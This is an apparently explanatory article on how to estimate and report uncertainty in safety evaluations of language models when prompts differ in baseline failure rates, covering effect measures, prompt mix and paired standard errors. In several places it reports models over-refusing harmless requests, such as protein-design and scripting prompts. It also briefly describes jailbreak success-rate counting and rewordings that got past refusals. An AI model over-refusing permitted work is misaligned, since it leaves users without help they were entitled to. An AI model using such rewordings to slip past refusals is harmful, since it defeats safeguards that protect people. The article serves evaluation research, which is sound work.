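# Reporting uncertainty in comparative AI evaluations when prompts differ in their baseline failure rates

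## What does it mean for each prompt to have its own baseline?

A comparative safety evaluation tests whether a change to an AI system, called an intervention, makes the system fail less often. The systems here are large language models, which write text in reply to a written request called a prompt. The intervention may be a new system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every request), a fine-tune (extra training on chosen examples) or a filter that blocks some requests or replies. Evaluators run the same set of prompts with and without the intervention and compare how often the model fails.

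The two conditions, baseline and intervention, are the arms of the comparison. A run is one response to one prompt, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n prompts and K runs per prompt in each arm, the test takes 2nK runs. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, with and without the software layer that turns a model into a scientific agent, and sampled each request three times per arm. Their second arm added capability, whereas a safety test would add a safeguard, but the layout is the same and the headline figure is also a difference between two rates. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer from GPT-5.2 in three tries rose from 2% to 20% with one of these software layers.

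A second language model, called the judge, usually scores each run by applying a written rubric to the request and the response. When the model under test takes actions as well as writing text, a program can sometimes do the scoring. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 risky tasks, then checked files, logs and servers to see whether the harm had occurred. Judges make mistakes, which a later section discusses; until then, the scores are assumed to be correct.

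What counts as a failure depends on the prompt. A model fails on a harmful request if it complies and on a harmless one if it refuses. Evaluators need both kinds, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B failed on 3.0% of the harmful prompts in a public test set and 31.0% of the harmless ones when it always chose its most probable next word. With some randomness in the choice, failures rose to 4.1% on the harmful prompts and fell to 27.0% on the harmless ones, opposite changes that a single pooled failure rate would have obscured.

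### Why a failure has a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next, even if nothing has changed.

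So each prompt has a failure probability, and in principle one could calculate it. Write x for the prompt and P(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the response y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Then

p0 = sum of P(y | x) over every response y that counts as a failure.

A prompt's baseline, p0, is the probability that the model fails on that prompt without the intervention. It is the sum of the probabilities of every response that counts as a failure, and the same sum with the intervention in place gives p1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes such a sum for refusals, over a short fixed list of refusing phrases. But nobody can list every way to refuse, let alone every way to comply with a harmful request, so evaluators run the prompt several times and count the failures.

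Some variation survives even at temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token and every p0 should be exactly 0 or 1. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were byte-for-byte identical across greedy runs on a fixed set of prompts. The computer handles requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. This can reverse a near-tie between two tokens, after which the rest of the text diverges. The verdicts changed much less than the wording, flipping on 1.0% to 4.3% of the cells.

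A baseline also applies only to a prompt's exact wording. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took requests that two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had refused and reworded each one 25 times. At least one rewording got past the refusal for 31.8% of the requests on GPT-4.1 and 27.7% on GPT-4o. Each rewording counts here as a different prompt with its own p0.

K independent runs give only a rough estimate of a prompt's baseline failure rate, p0. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is √(p0(1 − p0)/K) for the share of runs that fail. For a prompt that fails half the time and K = 5, it is about 22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the test, and for large samples it extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Here that is 44 points to each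 side, so an estimate of 50% would have an interval from 6% to 94%. Five runs per prompt can still give a fairly precise estimate of the average failure rate across 300 prompts, because the errors largely cancel.

The average effect depends on which prompts it covers. An evaluator may care about exactly the prompts in the test set (the tested-prompts target). More often, the test set represents a wider population of prompts, such as all the harmful chemistry questions that users might send, and the evaluator wants to know the average effect across that population (the new-prompts target). In that case, the choice of prompts adds uncertainty beyond the randomness of the runs.

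### An invented data set

The example throughout is an invented data set of 300 prompts in three groups of equal size. The evaluator sees only the scores and cannot tell which group a prompt belongs to.

| Hidden group | Prompts | p0 | p1 | p1 − p0, in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom fails | 100 | 0.20 | 1/17 (0.059) | −14.1 | 0.25 |
| Fails half the time | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −30.0 | 0.25 |
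| Usually fails | 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −30.0 | 0.25 |
| Average of all prompts | 300 | 0.500 | 0.253 | −24.7 | |

The per-prompt effect is the difference p1 − p0, and the average effect is the mean of that difference over the prompts, here a fall of 24.7 percentage points. The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), so a prompt that fails 80% of the time has odds of 4. The odds ratio is the odds under the intervention divided by the odds at baseline. The invented intervention has an odds ratio of 1/4 for every prompt, so its effect is completely uniform on that scale.

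### Do real baselines differ?

Prompts differ a lot in their baseline failure rates. The most direct evidence on small models comes from Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2026, latest version October). Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

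Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 runs. When only the seed varied, the share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of this variation was between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged the labels into two, the average share across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals.

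The paper presents these figures as evidence of instability, but the prompts whose label never changed are at least as informative here. Gemma refused in 78.5% of its runs. If every prompt had that same refusal probability, a prompt would have less than a 1% chance of being refused in all 20 runs (0.785^20 ≈ 0.008). In fact, 81.6% of the prompts kept the same label in all 20 runs. Most prompts must therefore have a refusal probability close to 0 or 1, with a minority spread out in between.

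Requests for copyrighted text make up much of that minority. In an exploratory breakdown, Larsen found that 89.3% of 112 copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 runs agreed, against 22% of 118 hacking prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword. The breakdown implies about 132 unstable prompts across copyright, hacking and misinformation, more than the paper reports for the whole prompt set on any one model, so either the categories overlap or the breakdown mixes models. The percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the ordering of the categories, which is plausible.

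There are other reasons for caution. The study has a single author and used small models. Two judge models gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses they both read, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The share of prompts with mixed labels also depends on how many times each prompt is run (K). A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show mixed labels in 64% of sets of 20 runs but in only 23% of sets of five, so the shares cannot be compared between studies with different K.

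There is less evidence on large models, but it points the same way. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public suites once to each of six commercial models, then gave each model four more tries at every non-harmful prompt it had refused. Claude Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and non-refusals on 10.1% of these prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol on 1.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15.0%. Jordan reasonably calls these order-of-magnitude figures, since other defensible ways of handling disagreement between the judges put the GPT-5.6 Sol share anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1%. The figures also cover only prompts that had already been refused once.

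A smaller set in the same paper is a clearer example. It has 60 questions that ask for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture, and each question was run ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 58.8% of the runs. If all 60 questions had shared that rate, we would expect the model to comply in all ten runs on about 0.3 of them. Jordan found 26 such questions. The other 34 averaged about 27% compliance, so many questions in this set also fall in the middle of the range.

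*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the baseline can depend on the subject of the request. The study gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each at temperature 0.7. On the harmless prompts, all about ordinary human proteins, four Anthropic models refused 10.1% of the runs that asked for structure prediction and 83.6% of those that asked for enzyme design. Two of the four, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each refused about a third of the harmless runs. If every harmless prompt had the same one-third chance of refusal, the two would have disagreed on roughly 100 of the 235 matched harmless trials, but they disagreed on only 6 of 703 matched trials across the whole benchmark. For this pair, p0 is close to 0 or 1 on nearly every prompt.

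A provider-side filter may explain that regularity. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence report that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals carried the same reason code. They interpret their results as measuring the deployed service, not the model alone. This distinction matters little to an evaluator comparing two versions of a service, since p0 then describes the whole service.

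The invented data set is less extreme than these examples, since all its baselines are far enough from 0 and 1 for the intervention to change the failure rate. Real prompt sets often contain many prompts that never fail, many that always fail, and some in between, whose number isn't known in advance.

### Three troubles

Unknown baselines can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong effect measure. In the invented data, the intervention changes every prompt's odds of failure by the same factor, yet it lowers the failure rate by 14.1 percentage points in one group and 30.0 in the others. A team that tested only the first group would report an effect about half the size of the one reported by a team that tested only the second, even if neither made a mistake. Switching to the odds ratio does not settle the matter, because the ratio computed from the two average failure rates is 0.34, which is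 not the ratio for any prompt in the set.

The interval can also be wrong even when the estimate is right. With K = 5, the baseline arm alone has 1,500 runs. The textbook formula for a proportion treats these as 1,500 draws at a common rate of 0.5, with a variance of 0.25 per run, and gives a standard error of 1.3 points. That variance is the sum of a between-prompt variance of 0.06, which measures how much the true failure probabilities differ across prompts, and an average within-prompt variance of 0.19, which measures how much outcomes vary across runs of the same prompt. For the tested prompts, only the within-prompt variance contributes, so the standard error is √(0.19/1,500), or 1.1 points, and the textbook interval is too wide. For new prompts from a population with the same mix, the between-prompt variance also contributes, divided by the number of prompts rather than the number of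 runs. The standard error is then √(0.06/300 + 0.19/1,500), or 1.8 points, and the textbook interval is too narrow. All three figures assume that the runs on a given prompt are independent, which can be false.

A few runs per prompt cannot show how many prompts are perfectly safe, or how many the intervention made worse. A prompt with p0 = 0.2 has a 33% chance of showing no failures in five runs, and a 41% chance in the four runs per task that Feng and colleagues used. With five runs each, about 36 of the 300 invented prompts would show no failures at baseline, although every one has a failure rate of at least 20%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) similarly argues that three or fewer samples per prompt cannot establish reliability under repeated use. If K stays at five, some of these quantities can be narrowed only to a range,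 even with unlimited prompts.

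## Which effect should be reported?

"The effect" of an intervention can mean several quantities, and they can differ widely on the same data. The table gives five of them for the invented data set. All are calculated from the true failure probabilities, so none of the differences between them are due to sampling error.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 25.3% − 50.0% | −24.7 points |
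| Ratio of the average rates | 25.3 / 50.0 | 0.51 |
| Average of the per-prompt ratios | mean of 0.29, 0.40 and 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio for each prompt | the same in every group | 0.25 |
| Odds ratio of the average rates | (0.253/0.747) / (0.5/0.5) | 0.34 |

A developer could truthfully claim that it cut failures by 49%, cut the failure rate by an average of 56% per prompt, or cut each prompt's odds of failure by 75%.

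The average effect is the easiest to interpret. In 1,000 runs spread evenly over the prompts, the intervention prevents about 247 failures. The ratio of the average rates is calculated from the same two numbers but doesn't show how large they are, since a fall from 2% to 1% gives almost the same ratio as a fall from 50.0% to 25.3%.

The average of the per-prompt ratios gives every prompt the same weight, including those that rarely fail. In the invented data, those prompts have the lowest ratio, 0.29, and pull the average down to 0.44. Weighting each ratio by its prompt's baseline failure rate instead gives (0.2 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.63)/1.5 = 0.51, which is again the ratio of the average rates. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) gives the general rule. The unweighted average is also hard to estimate, because the 36 or so invented prompts with no baseline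 failures in five runs would have no estimated ratio.

Odds ratios have one advantage, which is that they give the same comparison whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. Counting successes instead of failures turns an odds ratio of 0.25 into its inverse, 4. The ratio of the average rates doesn't invert this way. Failures fall by a factor of 0.51, but successes rise from 50.0% to 74.7%, a factor of 1.49, which is less than the inverse of 0.51.

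The drawback of odds ratios is that people read them as ratios of rates. In the protein-design study, Weidener and colleagues report an odds ratio of 21.03 comparing refusals by Anthropic's service with refusals by the other providers' services. If the others refused 5% of the time, that would imply a refusal rate of 53% for Anthropic's service, roughly ten times as high, but if they refused 30% of the time, it would imply 90%, three times as high.

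For most safety decisions, the average effect should come first, with both average rates next to it. A reader can calculate the ratio and the odds ratio from those two rates, but can't recover the rates from either ratio alone.

### Why the two odds ratios differ

The gap between 0.25 and 0.34 arises because the prompts have different baselines. If all 300 prompts had a baseline of 0.5, the intervention would take each of them from odds of 1 to odds of 0.25, a probability of 0.2. The average would fall from 50% to 20%, and the odds ratio of the averages would be 0.25, the same as for each prompt.

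If the baselines are instead 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their average is still 50%. The middle and top groups each fall by 30 points. The bottom group can fall by at most 20 points, and it falls by 14.1. The average therefore falls to 25.3% instead of 20%, and the corresponding odds are 0.34.

The gap grows as the baselines spread further apart. With baselines of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the same intervention lowers the average from 50% to 34.6%, an odds ratio of 0.53. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) does a similar calculation with two groups and also finds that the overall odds ratio gets closer to 1, or no effect, as the baseline risks move further apart.

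This happens because odds rise faster and faster as a probability approaches 1, so the odds of an average probability are not the average of the odds. In the invented data, the baseline odds (0.25, 1 and 4) have a mean of 1.75, and the odds under the intervention (1/16, 1/4 and 1) have a mean of 0.4375, exactly a quarter of the baseline mean. But an evaluator who averages the failure rates first and then converts them gets odds of 1 and 0.34.

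Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. A measure is collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give such weights for the difference and ratio of rates, and show that no general weights exist for the odds ratio. No weighted average of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 can equal 0.34. Medical statistics has many examples. In one from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), the odds ratio is 5 in each of two patient groups and 4.1 in the two combined. In a toy population in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), the overall odds ratio is almost twice that in either subgroup.

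Averaging the failure and success probabilities with geometric means (multiply the n values and take the nth root) preserves a constant odds ratio. In the invented data the resulting odds ratio is 0.25, as *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* proves it must be. This method is awkward for safety tests because a single prompt with a failure probability of zero makes the product zero, and because the result no longer corresponds to any number of failures that users would encounter.

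The gap between 0.25 and 0.34 arises without confounding, the distortion that occurs when a third factor influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. If doctors give a new drug mostly to their sickest patients, for example, the drug will look worse than it is. Prompts can't cause this in a paired test, because every prompt contributes K runs to each arm, so both arms have the same mix of prompts. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) makes the same point for randomized experiments, where the odds ratio fails to collapse even without a confounder.

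*Rothman diagrams* (2023) describes how epidemiology students learn to look for confounding by checking whether an estimate changes once they adjust for another variable. An evaluator with this habit who finds an odds ratio of about 0.34 from the pooled runs, and about 0.25 after adjusting for the prompt, may wrongly conclude that the pooled ratio is biased. The two ratios differ because 0.34 describes the change in the overall failure rate, while 0.25 describes the change for a single prompt. The average effect is a useful check because it is −24.7 points whether one pools the runs or averages over prompts. If the arms had different prompt mixes, the pooled average effect would generally be wrong too.

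### The average depends on the prompt mix

So far each invented group has had 100 prompts. Suppose another team builds its test set with 80% of the prompts in the group that rarely fails and 10% in each of the others. The model, the intervention and the effect on each prompt all stay the same.

| Measure | Equal thirds | 80%, 10%, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate at baseline | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Average rate with the intervention | 25.3% | 11.7% |
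| Average effect | −24.7 points | −17.3 points |
| Ratio of the average rates | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Odds ratio of the average rates | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Odds ratio for each prompt | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The intervention looks weaker on the new mix in percentage points but stronger in relative terms. Only the per-prompt odds ratio stays the same, because the data set was invented that way. Real interventions need not have a constant odds ratio. For example, a filter that blocks 60% of harmful answers, whatever the request, would give every prompt a ratio of rates of 0.40. Determining which measure, if any, is most nearly constant requires data.

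Real test sets can differ from real use far more than these two mixes differ from each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes a harassment test that uses deliberately difficult conversations. The model scored 0.822 for avoiding unsafe output, so it failed about 17.8% of the time. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially violate the same policy in conversations broadly representative of ordinary use.

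The two figures have different denominators, since most ordinary turns have nothing to do with harassment, and OpenAI warns that the method behind the second is experimental and sometimes has significant biases. Still, eliminating every harassment failure would lower the average failure rate by 17.8 points on the difficult set and 0.056 points on ordinary traffic. An improvement is easier to detect on the difficult set, but the traffic estimate is closer to what users would notice.

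An evaluator who knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use can weight the results by that frequency. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies models' compliance rate for each category of harmful request by the category's frequency in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This greatly changed which categories looked riskiest but did not change the ranking of the models.

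The ranking can, however, depend on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports both kinds of failure for 21 open models on the OR-Bench benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful ones. Pooling both kinds of failure into a single rate puts DeepSeek ahead when harmful prompts make up less than about 27% of the set, and Llama ahead above that.

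An intervention's effects can also cancel out in an average. If a system prompt lowers compliance with harmful requests by 20 percentage points and raises refusals of harmless requests by 5 points, the average failure rate doesn't change on a set where 80% of the requests are harmless. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of failure separately, even if they also combine them.

Reweighting also requires the evaluator to know each prompt's category. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted refusal rates for different demographic groups to reflect the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts, which moved some rates by up to 2.16 percentage points. They could do this because every prompt was labeled. The groups in the invented data have no labels, and labeling prompts by topic would help only to the extent that baselines differ more between topics than within them.

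### Floor and ceiling prompts

A prompt that fails 2% of the time at baseline can improve by at most 2 percentage points. An intervention with an odds ratio of 0.25 would improve it by 1.5 points. Prompts with such low failure rates are common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran safety prompts three times each at temperature 0 and, for several models, found no failures on a large majority of them.

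Ceiling prompts, at the other end, nearly always fail. An odds ratio of 0.25 moves a prompt from 98% to 92.5%, a fall of only 5.5 points. The limit is less strict here than at the floor, because a filter that recognizes the request could take the rate from 98% to zero. But an intervention that only makes failure somewhat less likely will often barely change the rate on ceiling prompts. With an odds ratio of 0.25, the largest possible fall is 33.3 points, for a prompt that starts at two thirds. The invented groups at 0.5 and 0.8 lie on either side of that peak, which is why they happen to fall by the same amount.

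A test set full of floor prompts makes any improvement look small. Some sets include them on purpose. In the set that Weidener and colleagues used, 15 of the 141 prompts are scripting tasks that a well-calibrated model should hardly ever refuse. If an intervention leaves these 15 unchanged, they shrink its average effect on refusals by about 11%. They are still worth running because failure rates on floor prompts can rise a lot, and the evaluator needs to know if an intervention makes a model refuse routine scripting work.

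Dropping the prompts that showed no baseline failures changes the question, because the reported effect then describes only the prompts that remain. It also biases the estimate if the evaluator uses the same runs to choose the prompts and to measure the effect. In the invented data with five runs per prompt, about 264 prompts would remain. Their true average effect is −26.0 points, but the estimate would be about −29.0. Some prompts remain only because they happened to fail unusually often in their five baseline runs, which makes the baseline failure rate look too high without affecting the intervention runs. Using separate baseline runs to choose the prompts would remove the bias, though the result would still describe a selected set.

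### Tested prompts or new prompts?

After settling the measure and the mix, an evaluator still has to decide which prompts the result is about. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. They write about the accuracy of a single model, but the distinction also applies to comparisons, because a failure rate is one minus an accuracy and an average effect is a difference between two failure rates. Benchmark accuracy therefore corresponds to the tested-prompts target and generalized accuracy to the new-prompts target.

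The choice of effect can change whether two models are found to differ. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its evaluation of 22 models on three benchmarks, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has the wider interval. A later section discusses the type of statistical model the NIST team recommends for estimating generalized accuracy.

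The argument for the tested-prompts target is that it requires no assumption about where the prompts came from. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends it for results on a published benchmark, comparisons of two models on the same problems, and audits of a fixed collection. In these cases, anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not sampling noise. The target also suits a developer who wants to know whether an update made the model worse on a fixed list of dangerous requests.

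Sometimes the test set is the whole population the evaluator cares about. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses models that sort research abstracts for a literature review. Researchers who have the correct label for every abstract in the review have the complete population, and the paper advises being very clear about which population any reported interval refers to. Even then, results vary randomly from run to run.

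The argument for targeting new prompts is that users will send requests that no test set includes. Release decisions usually depend on how the model handles those requests, so an interval for the tested prompts alone would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ye cites a study of repeated code-writing tests in which the ordinary pooled interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

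The new-prompts target is usually the right one for a release decision, but it assumes that the test prompts resemble a random sample from the population of interest, and safety test sets often violate that assumption. OpenAI built its difficult conversations around cases that earlier models had handled badly. An interval for "new prompts" computed from such a set describes other conversations chosen in the same way. The wider interval accounts for chance in which conversations were drawn from that population, but not for users sending a different mix. If users send the 80%, 10%, 10% mix and the test set is split into equal thirds, the estimate will approach −24.7 points as the test set grows, while the true effect for users is −17.3 points.

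The choice of interval also depends on whether the models, as well as the prompts, are treated as a sample. Weidener and colleagues give two intervals for their odds ratio of 21.03. One allows for similarity among responses to the same prompt and runs from 14.58 to 30.34. The other allows for similarity among responses from the same model and runs from 5.70 to 77.55. The narrower interval is appropriate for a claim about these 19 models on other prompts of the same kind. A claim about models in general needs the wider interval, and perhaps data from more than four Anthropic models.

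### When can two failure rates be compared?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's refusals, obtains a harmful answer. Researchers use it to compare attacks and to check whether a safeguard has helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They consider a comparison meaningful when the rates estimate comparable quantities, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each rate validly measures its quantity.

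Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The older method got one response per request, while the newer one sampled 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The attack counted as a success if that response was harmful. The rate of 0.89 is therefore close to the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, while 0.31 is the chance of success in a single attempt.

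The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled responses to 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single response stayed around 0.2 at most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Much of the newer attack's apparent power therefore came from how its success was counted. These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model with some randomness in its output.

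The same mistake could reverse the sign of the invented result. At baseline, a single run fails 50.0% of the time on average. With the intervention, a prompt has on average a 63.4% chance of failing at least once in five runs. An evaluator comparing these two numbers would conclude that the intervention made the model worse by 13.4 points. Using five runs in both arms gives a fair comparison, 88.0% against 63.4%, but it compares the chance of at least one failure, which depends on K, rather than the single-run rate. With 50 runs per arm, the figures would be 100.0% and 98.4%, and an intervention that halves the single-run failure rate would look almost useless. The 50-run figures may be the right ones to use if attackers can freely try 50 times, but the single-run rate is the relevant one for ordinary users who ask once.

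A comparison can be invalid even when it counts failures the same way in both arms. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permissible. A system prompt that made the model refuse those two would be scored as a safety improvement, although it would add two failures under the definition used here.

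## How is the average effect estimated, and how wide is its interval?

When every prompt runs in both arms, the mean of the paired differences is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, however much the baseline failure rates differ. Suppose a prompt fails in three of its five baseline runs and one of its five intervention runs. Its paired difference is 20% − 60%, or −40 percentage points. This is a very rough estimate of the effect on that prompt, but it is unbiased because each arm's failure share equals the true failure probability on average. The mean over 300 prompts is therefore also unbiased, even if a prompt's runs are not independent.

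Evaluators should average within each prompt first and then across prompts. Pooling the runs in each arm gives the same estimate only if every prompt has the same number of runs. Otherwise, prompts with more runs get extra weight.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to make it safer. They then gave each of 200 harmful prompts eight times to the original model and eight times to the fine-tuned one. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, an average effect of −5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.6 to −3.5. Differences between prompts don't bias this estimate, but they affect how wide the interval should be.

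### Where the uncertainty comes from

Imagine drawing one prompt at random from the population and computing its paired difference. The result varies for two reasons. The intervention helps some prompts more than others, and K runs per arm measure the effect on any one prompt imprecisely. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up:

variance of one paired difference = B + W/K.

B is the variance of the per-prompt effects, p1 − p0. W is the within-prompt variance of a single run, summed over the two arms, which is the mean over prompts of p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1). Averaging K runs divides W by K, provided the runs are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given prompt one run's outcome carries no information about another's. Averaging over n independently drawn prompts divides the whole sum by n. The variance of the mean paired difference is then

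(B + W/K)/n for the new-prompts target, and

W/(nK) for the tested-prompts target.

B drops out of the second formula because the effects on the tested prompts are fixed numbers, so only the noise in the runs remains. The mathematics is old, and Miller (2024) brought it to language-model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger unseen population.

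Neither formula contains the spread of the baselines. If an intervention lowered every failure probability by 10 percentage points, B would be zero even if the baselines ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

In the invented data set, the per-prompt effects are −14.1, −30.0 and −30.0 points, so B is 0.0056 (a standard deviation of 7.5 points). The within-prompt variances are 0.190 at baseline and 0.155 with the intervention, so W is 0.345. With K = 5, W/K is 0.069, about 12 times B. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points. The last column applies the textbook formula for a proportion to the 1,500 runs in each arm.

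| Quantity | New prompts | Tested prompts | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Average effect | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.71 |

An estimate of −24.7 points would have a 95% interval from −27.8 to −21.6 for new prompts and from −27.7 to −21.7 for the tested ones. The choice between these two targets changes the standard error of the baseline rate by 60%, but it hardly matters for the average effect here because the invented intervention has fairly similar effects on all prompts. A real intervention's effects may vary more.

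### What pairing removes

For new prompts, the average effect has a smaller standard error than the baseline rate (1.58 versus 1.81), even though it combines noise from two arms. If the test set happens to contain too many prompts that fail often, both arms' failure rates go up, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the excess.

Write V0 and V1 for the between-prompt variances of the failure probabilities in the two arms, and C for their covariance, which is positive when the prompts that fail most at baseline also fail most with the intervention. Then

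B = V0 + V1 − 2C.

In the invented data, V0 is 0.060, V1 is 0.034 and 2C is 0.088, so subtracting 2C cancels nearly all of V0 + V1. An evaluator who computes a correct standard error for each arm but combines them as if the arms had used different prompts leaves out 2C, and gets a standard error for the difference of 2.33 points instead of 1.58. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about coding tests, where an unpaired analysis counts the spread between easy and hard tasks twice.

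Pairing reduces the standard error more when the same prompts tend to fail in both arms. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. In the invented data, with five runs per prompt, the correlation between the two arms' failure shares is about 0.55. Readers need this correlation to calculate the paired standard error from the two rates' standard errors, so both Miller and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommend reporting it along with the difference.

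Pairing helps less when the intervention has an extreme effect. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured the gain from pairing for image classifiers tested on clean and degraded versions of the same pictures. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% under digital corruptions, but by less than 10% under the most extreme condition, where the variance of the degraded scores collapsed. Pairing would also help little with a safety intervention that stopped nearly every failure. V1 and C would both be close to zero, B would be close to V0, and pairing would cancel almost nothing.

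### When pooling makes the interval too narrow

The pooled formula counts both the between-prompt and the within-prompt variance of each arm, so it gives the difference a variance of (V0 + V1 + W)/(nK). The correct variance for new prompts, over the same denominator, is (KB + W)/(nK). Pooling makes the interval too narrow when

K × B > V0 + V1.

In the invented data, V0 + V1 is 0.094 and B is 0.0056, a ratio of 16.7, so the pooled interval is too wide up to 16 runs per prompt and too narrow from 17 on. At 50 runs per prompt, it would imply a standard error of 0.54 points instead of the correct 0.65. For the average effect on the tested prompts alone, the pooled interval is too wide at any number of runs per prompt.

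For a single failure rate, the pooled interval becomes too narrow much sooner. The condition is K × V0 > V0, which holds from the second run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For the typical model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set. In their simulations, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the true population average only 60% to 72% of the time.

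If an intervention's effects vary across prompts, the pooled standard error of a difference can be too small even with few runs per prompt. For example, an invented filter applied to the same 300 invented prompts might stop every failure on half the prompts in each group and do nothing for the other half. The average effect is −25.0 points, almost the same as before, and the pooled standard error with five runs is still 1.71. But the per-prompt effects range from −80 points to zero, B is 0.0925, and the correct standard error for new prompts is 2.23. The pooled interval is too narrow from two runs per prompt onward, and at five runs the 95% interval would cover the true effect only about 87% of the time. The pooled formula depends only on the two average rates, so it gives nearly the same standard error for the filter as for the original intervention.

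The figures from Latif and colleagues allow a rough check on real data. Their interval implies a standard error of about 1.05 points, while pooling the 1,600 runs per arm would give 1.17. At eight runs per prompt, pooling would have made the interval for that intervention slightly too wide.

### Computing the interval from the scores

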